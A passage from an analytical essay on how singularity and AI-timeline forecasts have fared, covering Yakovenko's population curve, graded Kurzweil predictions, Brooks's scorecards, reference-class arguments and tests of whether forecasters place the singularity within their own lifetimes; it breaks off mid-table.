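Yakovenko attributes the departure from the hyperbola after 2000 to the length of a human life. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the growth time (the population divided by its yearly increase) equals the number of years left before the end date. It was about 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago. He argues that it can't keep shrinking once it nears the length of a human life, so the curve has to bend. In his fit, the growth time never falls below 64 years.

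The actual growth time has been shorter than that, about 43 years at the 1963 peak of 2.3 percent a year, and some countries have grown faster. A human lifetime may be a natural scale for changes in population, but it isn't a strict limit, and it doesn't explain why parents chose smaller families.

Yakovenko's formula replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. Population would have to fall by an average of 75 million people a year. Only about 60 million people die each year now, so even allowing for an ageing population, births would almost have to stop. The decline is this steep because the formula is nearly symmetrical around 2030, with population falling about as quickly as it rose. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. Like the 1960 formula, Yakovenko's fits the past well but gives an implausible forecast.

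### A failed forecast or a broken loop?

This forecast is one of the best examples critics of the singularity could cite. Its curve fit the data closely, and the forecasters gave a plausible mechanism and a margin of error. The curve outperformed most experts for two decades, but it still failed completely.

Some defenders draw a different lesson, which Yakovenko's own equations help to explain. He uses F for everything that helps a population grow, such as knowledge and technology. Leaving out the constants,

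dN/dt = F · N

dF/dt = N · F

More knowledge makes the population grow faster, and more people add to knowledge faster. Together the two effects produce hyperbolic growth. If the first effect stops and the population stays constant, the second equation still applies, but with N fixed it describes ordinary exponential growth. Knowledge then keeps increasing but no longer reaches infinity at a finite date.

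The blogger Scott Alexander told a similar story about the world economy in "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019). He credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and labelled the post "very speculative". In his account, economic growth sped up for as long as extra wealth led to extra people, who had extra ideas. Around 1960, extra wealth stopped leading to extra people, and growth stopped accelerating. Machines that could do research would restore the link between wealth and ideas, because a richer world could build more of them.

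David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fits a model with accelerating growth and random shocks to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, though Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. He concluded that the long record gives little support to the usual assumption that growth will stay steady, and that machines able to replace human labour could make growth accelerate again.

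This is a reasonable account of what happened to population, but it has weaknesses as support for a singularity. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of total output largely follow estimates of population. Roodman's series is therefore not an independent second case of hyperbolic growth. Restoring the link also wouldn't guarantee hyperbolic growth. If the number of machine researchers rises in proportion to F and discoveries don't get harder, the second equation becomes dF/dt = F², which is hyperbolic. If discoveries get harder quickly enough, as Thorstad expects, growth will be exponential or slower even with machines doing all the research.

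Alexander and Roodman also identified the broken link decades after it broke. They may still be right, and figures for individual countries would have shown the same problem in 1960, but their explanation has not yet passed a test of its own. They have replaced a failed forecast with one that depends on machines being able to do what additional people used to do.

This one case is enough to refute the rule that a good fit and a sensible mechanism justify believing in the end date, but it can't show how often such forecasts fail. People remember this paper because it predicted that everyone would be squeezed to death on a Friday the thirteenth. A duller forecast that came true would not have had a conference in Vienna, as this one did. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

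## How singularity forecasts have fared, and which past forecasts are comparable

Kurzweil has made many forecasts that anyone can grade. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029, and grading a whole chapter prevents a reader from picking only the hits or only the misses. Money as well as reputation depends on how accurate the forecasts are. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* lists Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training, among the ventures that rely on the credibility of his vision.

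### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In 2010, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and graded them himself. He judged 127 of them, or 86 percent, correct, rating 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct. He rated another 17 partly correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sought a more independent check in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A separate group of volunteers from the website Youtopia rated the predictions more harshly. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

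In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise, and 34 graders judged 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52 percent of the verdicts were "false", 12 percent were "true" and 12 percent were "weakly true".

| Year predicted | Statements | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 147 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% (he called 12% partly correct) |
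| 2009 | 172 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | 172 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The 2019 graders were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and they called all five false. Kurzweil had expected people to make phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that they could not tell whether the other person was in the room. The graders gave their highest marks for accuracy to his prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. They gave almost equally high marks to a prediction that was much harder to make in 1999, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

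Some of Kurzweil's admirers say he is right about what will happen but wrong about when, because many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If everything arrives ten years late, the human-level AI he expects in 2029 will arrive in 2039. If everything instead takes twice as long as he expects, a forecast he made in 1999 for 2029 will come true in 2059, and one he made in 2005 for 2045 will come true in 2085. Neither rule fits every case. Chipmakers still use silicon, although he expected them to have moved to carbon nanotubes. His predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 and came true in 2020 only because of a pandemic.

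His predictions about software have done better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps became good enough for everyday use only shortly before his 2019 deadline, but few people who had seen the translation programs of 1999 would have expected them to. This counts in his favour because his forecast for 2029 depends mostly on software.

### How the counting changes the score

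Kurzweil and the volunteers graded the same predictions, so the gap between 86 percent and 42 percent comes from how they read the statements, what they knew about the technology, and how they counted. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which makes one right out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have marked it wrong. Someone who expected no intelligent roads at all would also have been right about the local ones.

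Splitting predictions into smaller claims can greatly change a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions and gets five right. If a grader splits one correct prediction into ten true claims, the score rises to 14 out of 19, or 74 percent. If the grader instead splits one wrong prediction into ten false claims, the score falls to 5 out of 19, or 26 percent. Kurzweil's predictions often depend on one another in this way, so a single mistake about virtual reality makes a whole paragraph false. The score also depends on how strict the grader is. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent, and said it would be higher if he graded sentence by sentence.

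Vague words leave even more room for disagreement. The 2019 graders disagreed most about the statement that computation would be everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Readers can choose almost any threshold for "everywhere" and "rarely".

Even if people agreed on the percentage of Kurzweil's predictions that came true, it would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can raise his score by adding a few predictions that are certain to come true. One of Armstrong's readers suggested having ordinary people accept or reject Kurzweil's new predictions, then checking ten years later whether he had done better than they had.

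Forecasters could also attach a probability to each statement. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Leaving out the undecided cases, the nine volunteers marked Kurzweil right about 48 percent of the time. If he had given every statement an 86 percent chance, his score would have been

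0.48 × 0.14² + 0.52 × 0.86² ≈ 0.39

which is worse than admitting ignorance every time. Kurzweil didn't state probabilities, so this measures only the overconfidence in his self-assessment. His predictions may still have been more useful than most people's, because many of them were specific and unusual.

### The Turing-test bet and Vinge's window

Kurzweil has accepted much stricter terms for one of his main predictions. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each man staked $10,000, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three people, by text. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must rank at least as high as two of the three people when the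 judges order the candidates by how human they seem.

The bet still appears to be open. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran a shorter test in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular character. This more than meets the standard in Turing's 1950 prediction, about 25 years after the date he gave. It also makes a win for Kurzweil more likely, though questioners have many more chances to spot a machine in two hours than in five minutes. A win wouldn't confirm his broader claim that AI will match people at every ability by 2029.

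Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029, and since 2005 that the singularity will come in 2045. He repeated both dates in his 2024 book. He can't be accused of postponing the event, but a forecaster should sometimes change his mind. By 2022 the price of computing had fallen much less than his formula predicted, while language models had advanced faster than many critics expected. These developments may have offset each other, but it would be a coincidence if they did so exactly.

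Vinge's forecast is closer to its deadline. His 1993 paper gave the window of 2005 to 2030 and also predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without any clear sign that they had. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the 2005 to 2030 window and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future.

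He said only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside the window. Suppose this meant a 10 percent chance of its coming earlier, a 10 percent chance of its coming later, and an 80 percent chance spread evenly over the 26 years in between. At the end of 2026, the four remaining years would hold about 12 percent of the original probability, against 10 percent for all later dates. If the singularity hasn't happened by then, the chance that it will still arrive within the window is

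12 / (12 + 10) ≈ 55 percent

On his own terms, then, and without any other evidence, he would be almost as likely to miss the window as to hit it.

### Failed prophecies and moved dates

The best-known study of people whose prediction failed is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Their observers secretly joined the small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who said she received messages from another planet. She predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers, some of whom had given up their jobs. When neither came, she announced that God had called off the flood because of the light her group had spread. According to the psychologists, members who had avoided reporters then began calling newspapers to win converts. Festinger argued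 that finding new believers made it less painful to have been wrong.

Festinger's study of a flying-saucer group has recently lost much of its authority. Thomas Kelly, who read Festinger's unsealed papers, argued in 2025 that the group had sought converts before the predicted date, that most members soon gave up the belief, and that the observers had influenced events. The study is now weak evidence about how flying-saucer groups behave, as it always was about engineers who publish forecasts.

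Even so, Martin's new message is a clear example of evasion, because she explained the failure with a claim nobody could check. Similarly, followers of Charles Taze Russell, whose movement gave rise to the Jehovah's Witnesses, expected the present world to end in 1914 and later taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven that year. Someone who announced that the singularity had arrived but that nothing measurable had changed would be evading failure in the same way.

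Postponing a date can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, which gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, she will still give it a 50 percent chance of arriving within the next 20. Her 50 percent date moves back by a year every year, even though her yearly estimate hasn't changed.

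Her forecast still loses credibility if she is wrong. She originally gave only a 25 percent chance that human-level AI would take more than 40 years, while a rival who put the yearly chance of its arrival at 1 percent gave 67 percent. If 40 years pass without human-level AI, the evidence favours the rival's forecast by a factor of about 2.7. If no wait, however long, would count against a prediction, it is no longer a forecast.

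Daniel Kokotajlo's revision of *AI 2027* looks like a response to evidence. In November 2025 he said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and he gave a new date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He changed the date before the original one had passed, gave a reason that others could check against measurements, and didn't redefine the event. To be learning from evidence, he would also have to be willing to move the date earlier if progress sped up. A forecaster who can already predict that next year's evidence will push her date back, whatever that evidence is, should push it back now.

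### Grading the sceptics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has kept the most careful public record of predictions among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He labelled each event "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

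Brooks (2019) explains the grading in his first scorecard. A prediction of "no earlier than 2025" counts as correct if the event hasn't happened when 2025 begins, even if it never happens. Of his 18 predictions about cars, 17 say only that something won't happen before a certain date or in his lifetime. Someone who thought none of these things would ever happen would have got the same marks on most of the 18. Kurzweil mostly predicts that things will exist by a given date, so a general delay lowers his score and raises Brooks's. Brooks recognised the problem and said he might later mark himself too optimistic about events that were years overdue.

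Brooks's predictions have mostly been right so far. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that they "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". For example, he said that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. His most impressive prediction gave both an earliest and a latest date. He said that the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would build on papers already published. Language models fit this well, though Brooks admits that he had no idea they would be what emerged and that he was lucky with the date.

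Driverless taxis are a harder case for him. He predicted that no such service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now offers roughly this in several cities, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, puts cases like this in a category called "hemming and hawing", which he added in 2025. He argues that Waymo's cars still depend on remote staff who can give them instructions. He has some evidence for this, because during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars blocked junctions while they waited for someone to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

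Brooks's 2019 scorecard already ruled out a human driver operating the car remotely, so he didn't invent this requirement after the event. But Waymo's staff only advise the car while its software drives, and passengers can already make the journeys he had predicted wouldn't be possible before 2032. A strict grader would probably mark the prediction wrong. If Brooks deserves the benefit of the doubt here, Kurzweil deserves it for some of his near misses. Brooks was stricter with himself about another prediction, that 50 large American cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers, which makes that prediction easier to prove wrong.

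The earliest date for the first limited driverless taxi service also differs between his tables, from 2022 in the 2019 table to 2021 in the 2026 one. This is probably a copying mistake, but it is a good reason for someone other than the forecaster to keep a copy of the forecasts.

In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94 percent. This figure has the same weakness as Kurzweil's self-assessed 86 percent, because Marcus chose the predictions and marked them himself.

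Forecasters who state probabilities are easier to grade fairly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave it about a 2 percent chance, and experts in the field gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

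These results don't conflict with Brooks's. He says that people often confuse the speed of research with the speed at which companies deploy new technology. The experts were too pessimistic about what AI systems could do in tests, while Brooks was right that cars and robots would spread slowly. A singularity forecast that includes rapid changes in factories and power stations can be right only if both research and deployment are fast.

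### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic (May 2026) | An AI builds its successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
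| Kurzweil | AI matches people at every ability | 2029 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (June 2026) | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts (June 2026) | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Marcus says artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. That is compatible with all but the earliest of these dates. Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a short list of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. Its stricter question also requires the system to assemble a model car.

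The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert also gives only an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. The chance by 2050 is therefore about

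0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

so 2050 is not quite an even bet. None of these forecasts is about the singularity itself.

### Which past cases should count?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases whose success rate they use to judge a new one. An insurer does this when it prices a young driver's policy. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), a blog post, quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach on the difficulty that a single event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. The young driver, for example, may also be a nurse, live in a village and own a red car.

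In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. He said this class is huge and none of its members has ever come true. He therefore gave the singularity a very low probability and invited readers to find a class that would give it a better chance.

A record of no successes doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a chance from a record, gives

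(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

For 100 failed prophecies, the result is 1/102, or about 1 percent. A thousand independent failures would lower it to 0.1 percent, but many prophets copied one another, so their failures were not all independent.

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared the singularity to domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, all futures from his childhood that had never arrived. These examples show that being able to picture something is no evidence that it will happen. But he listed only failures, leaving out video calls and pocket telephones, which did arrive.

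A fairer sample comes from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002, Richard Albright asked a panel to grade the list. The panel found that a little under half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, including about 80 percent of those in computing and communications.

Earlier predictions about AI are another class of comparable forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five of them, including one from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. Other researchers have collected 95 predictions of human-level AI. Von Foerster's population curve belongs to a different class, growth curves that reach infinity at a fixed date.

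### Past jumps in economic growth

Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, compares the predicted singularity with past jumps in growth, which he also counts as singularities. *Economics Of The Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) divides human history into periods of steady growth. Hunter-gatherers doubled their numbers about every 250,000 years. After the invention of farming, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. Hanson writes that if this happened again, the economy would double in a week to a month. His figures give a somewhat slower result, between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60).

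He estimates when the next jump might come by counting how many times the economy doubled in each period. It doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and about ten so far under industry, so another jump already seems overdue. He also considers an earlier period in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, which would put the next jump at around 2075. Ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had estimated from historical trends that a change was roughly a century and a half away. Hanson has thus used the history of growth to reach dates ranging from the present to about 2150.

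The probability depends just as heavily on how someone counts. There have been two jumps in 26 doublings, or one in 13. Forty years at today's growth rate contain about 2.7 doublings, so the chance of a jump in the next 40 years would be

1 − (12/13)^2.7 ≈ 19 percent

But there have been only two jumps in two million years, so counting in years would make the chance of another within 40 years about 1 in 25,000. Counting in doublings makes more sense if a larger economy produces more inventions, as Hanson thinks, but then the result depends on a theory of growth as well as on past cases. Hanson warned that it would be foolish to expect all patterns to continue, and also foolish to ignore them.

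Kurzweil and others use measured trends in computing as their reference class. This class has the best data, but it supports only a forecast that computing will get cheaper.

| Reference class | Past record | Rough chance within a few decades |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | None true out of, say, 100 | 1% |
| Jumps in growth, counted by year | Two in two million years | 0.004% |
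| Jumps in growth, counted by doubling | Two in 26 doublings | 19% |
| Innovations on the 1967 list | Somewhat under half on time | 45% |
| Computing innovations on the 1967 list | About four-fifths on time | 80% |
| Trends in computing prices | Many past trends continued | No figure for a singularity |

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that taw's scepticism also belonged to a reference class, "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he said had never been right either. He calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another class.

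Yudkowsky explained his objection in a longer reply, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, on average. Similarly, students who expect to hand in an essay ten days early, but have always finished the day before the deadline, will probably finish the day before again. Past cases are a good guide here because they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another, which Yudkowsky compares to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

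He argues that the singularity doesn't belong in the same class as the prophet Daniel's apocalypse or the invention of farming. If he had to choose a class, it would contain the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outpace evolution. But he would rather reason from causes to weak, vague predictions than from surface similarities. A prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly has no date, so it can never be proved wrong.

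Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion. In *Parsing The Parable*, he had already denied that his comparison was the only good one or that it overrides arguments about how the machines would work. He thinks the two approaches are usually about equally valuable. He also repeated his complaint about untested abstractions and asked how well people had done when they reasoned with ideas such as "self-improvement". That is a fair question, because choosing causes by intuition can be as arbitrary as choosing comparisons.

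### What could justify one choice?

Roko, a reader of taw's post, explained why reference classes work. Things that people group by visible features often also share hidden features that determine what happens to them. For example, essays by the same student share the student's habits. On this view, a class is useful to the extent that its members succeed or fail for the same reasons.

That counts against taw's class. The new world promised in the Book of Revelation depends on God, while the one promised in Good's account of an intelligence explosion depends on returns to research. The 1967 list is a better comparison by this standard, because its items depended on engineering, cost and demand, as AI does. But most of them were single products, and none involved a machine that took over the research.

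A commenter on *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggests using only cases that belong to several reference classes at once. These cases resemble the new one more closely, but there are fewer of them. Restricting the cases to forecasts about computing leaves dozens, and restricting them further to computing that would transform the whole economy leaves perhaps a handful. With enough conditions, the only case left is the singularity, which has no track record. *Multitudinous outside views* makes the related point that people need some idea of similarity before they can choose a class, so the choice is a judgement.

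A forecaster can at least choose the reference class before looking at its success rate, include every case that fits, and test the same method on earlier inventions. Knowledge of causes can also show how much weight to give the success rate. In 1900, attempts at powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine and attempts at perpetual motion both had a success rate of zero. That rate was a bad guide to powered flight, which succeeded in 1903, but a good guide to perpetual motion, which has never been achieved. Birds had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, whereas the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion.

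When several classes seem defensible, the forecaster can average their estimates. Giving equal weight to estimates of 1, 19 and 45 percent produces about 22 percent. If taw's class gets 80 percent of the weight and the others get 10 percent each, the average is still about 7 percent. The forecaster would have to be almost certain that only taw's class was relevant to get close to zero.

Direct evidence then changes the starting figure. Suppose the progress of AI since 2010 is 20 times more likely if a singularity is coming than if it isn't. A person who began at 1 percent should now be at about 17 percent, and one who began at 45 percent should be at about 94 percent. They would still disagree, even though both had taken the evidence into account. If the evidence were 1,000 times more likely instead of 20, both would be above 90 percent. Evidence that strong would probably have to come from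 the singularity process itself, for instance from machines that repeatedly cut the time it takes to design a better successor.

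## Whether forecasters place the singularity within their own lifetimes, and whether it matters

Most people have to take a forecaster's word for at least part of a forecast, so it matters whether forecasters believe what they want to believe. Some critics say that people who hope machines will save them from death expect the machines to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die.

### How a lost talk became a "law"

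The charge that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes goes back to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab. In 1993 she gave a talk titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria. Rodney Brooks, who had supervised her as a postdoc, describes the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Maes had looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and she plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy. Brooks writes that the two matched for each person.

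Nobody can check this result, because Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) lists a piece by her, but its title is "Building Artificial Creatures". Brooks doesn't say how many people she found or who they were. A perfect match would be surprising in any data about people's beliefs, so he may have remembered the plot as tidier than it was.

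The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while writing *Radical Evolution* (2005), and thought it applied to other technologies too. Kevin Kelly, who had criticized Kurzweil's curves, turned the two observations into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He defined the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law is that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall before that date.

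With a researcher's help, Kelly collected all the singularity predictions he could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. In half of the cases, the forecaster would live to see the predicted singularity if he reached 100. That is short of the majority needed to support the law, and 100 is 20 years more than the lifespan Kelly gives for his own generation. With a limit that high, even a forty-year-old who expects the singularity in 59 years counts as support for the law.

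Forum readers later disputed several of his dates. His chart gave 2004 for Nick Bostrom, who had spread his estimate across the whole century, and 2005 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the low end of a range Yudkowsky later disavowed. It gave 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500" years. Even if these dates were right, they would fit the motive badly. Bostrom would have been 31 and Yudkowsky 26, too young to need rescuing, and Minsky would have been 143, well beyond a human lifespan.

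Kelly also suggested an explanation that doesn't involve a fear of death. He thought people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they place whatever they can imagine within their own lifetimes. He pointed out that forecasts of other large changes, including China's economy overtaking America's and world population peaking, also clustered around 2040. A wish for immortality is unlikely to explain those forecasts, so if they do cluster, something else must produce at least some of the pattern.

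### The ages of the best-known forecasters

Kurzweil was born in 1948, Vinge in 1944, Good in 1916 and Turing in 1912. Chalmers, born in 1966, is a useful comparison because he gave only a very wide range of dates.

| Forecaster | Age when he made the forecast | Forecast | Age he reaches in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 38 | A machine does well in his test by about 2000 | 88 |
| Good | 48 | Ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000 | 84 |
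| Vinge | 48 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 61 to 86 |
| Kurzweil | 51 | Human-level AI in 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 57 | Singularity in 2045 | 97 |
| Chalmers | 44 | Human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 | up to 134 |

None of these forecasts is for the specific year the forecaster turned seventy. In 1965, a British man of 48 could expect to live into his early seventies, so Good's deadline fell about ten years after his likely death. He lived to 92, long enough to see the forecast fail. Vinge died in 2024 at 79, six years before the end of his forecast window.

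Kurzweil's date for human-level AI fits the charge best, since an American man of his generation who had reached his fifties could expect to live to about 80. His date for the singularity fits much worse. He rejected the early 2030s, when he would be in his eighties, although a lower threshold would have allowed an earlier date, which is an odd choice if he was trying to place the singularity within his lifetime.

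However, Kurzweil doesn't need to reach 2045 unaided. He expects medicine to start extending lives substantially in the decade before, so the important date for him is when that begins. He has also arranged for a company to freeze his body if he dies too soon. Both plans show how badly he wants to survive, but they also make the exact date of the singularity less important to his survival, and the charge depends on that date.

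Minsky was equally open about his hopes. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he wrote that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains and could then choose how long they lived, "with the option of immortality". His estimate of 5 to 500 years shows that someone can want this very much without predicting that he will live to see it.

### What 95 predictions show

A few famous examples can't show whether forecasters in general place the singularity within their own lifetimes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic test. It used 257 statements about the future of AI, made since 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking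 the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the predictions. For each, they subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the year predicted for AI. If forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time for them to see it, most of the results should be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero.

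Sotala also made a simpler check on 65 of the predictions, assuming that everyone lives to 80. If Kelly's law held, most of them would place human-level AI within the forecaster's lifetime, but only 31 did. Some people had made several predictions, so Sotala repeated the count using only each person's earliest one, and 19 of 46 fell within the forecaster's lifetime.

In *AI timeline predictions*, a post about an early version of the analysis, Armstrong reported that 6 of 37 forecasts, or 16 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is only slightly more than chance would produce. Sotala listed the 37 differences between the forecast date and the expected death, and 29 of them lie between 41 years before death and 34 years after it. If those 29 were evenly spaced, about four would fall within five years of death.

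The same list allows a sharper test. Someone who hopes AI will save him should care whether it comes five years before his death or five years after, so many forecasts should fall just before the forecaster's expected death and very few just after. Seven forecasts fall in the ten years before expected death, five in the ten years after, and two in the same year. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least as uneven as seven to five about three times in four.

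Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which over a third of the forecasts put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them or when. One explanation is that a forecaster who names such a date gets credit for working on something important but will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. This is also a motive, but it concerns the forecaster's reputation rather than his survival.

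### Corrections to the data

The paper also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion was unsupported. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, Brooks, Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups.

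Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said there had been a misunderstanding about what the data meant. In 2017 MIRI added a warning to the paper that its original findings rested on a dataset error. The warning is broader than the mistake Grace described. The comparison with lifespans didn't use the faulty column, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but any errors Armstrong made in reducing vague statements to single years remain.

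The correction shows that the 15-to-25-year pattern is common but far from universal. When Armstrong divided the forecasters properly, 54 percent of researchers working specifically on AGI predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of people outside both AI and futurism.

The research group AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages and most repeat predictions by the same person, and adding a few missing predictions, which left 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the number of years he expected to wait. A correlation of −1 would mean that the wait falls in a straight line as age rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Age therefore accounts for about 0.03 percent of the variation in the forecasts.

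This rules out a strong effect but not a weak one. Even if the forecaster's age was known for all 65 predictions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.26 and 0.23. A few forecasts that place the singularity a century or more away can also hide a modest pattern among the rest.

### Why short forecasts can look like wishful ones

Suppose one group of forecasters always expects AI at the age of 80, and another always expects it in 20 years, whatever their age.

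| Age now | Wait if the date is always age 80 | Wait if the date is always 20 years away | Age at arrival in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 20 years | 50 |
| 45 | 35 years | 20 years | 65 |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years | 80 |
| 75 | 5 years | 20 years | 95 |

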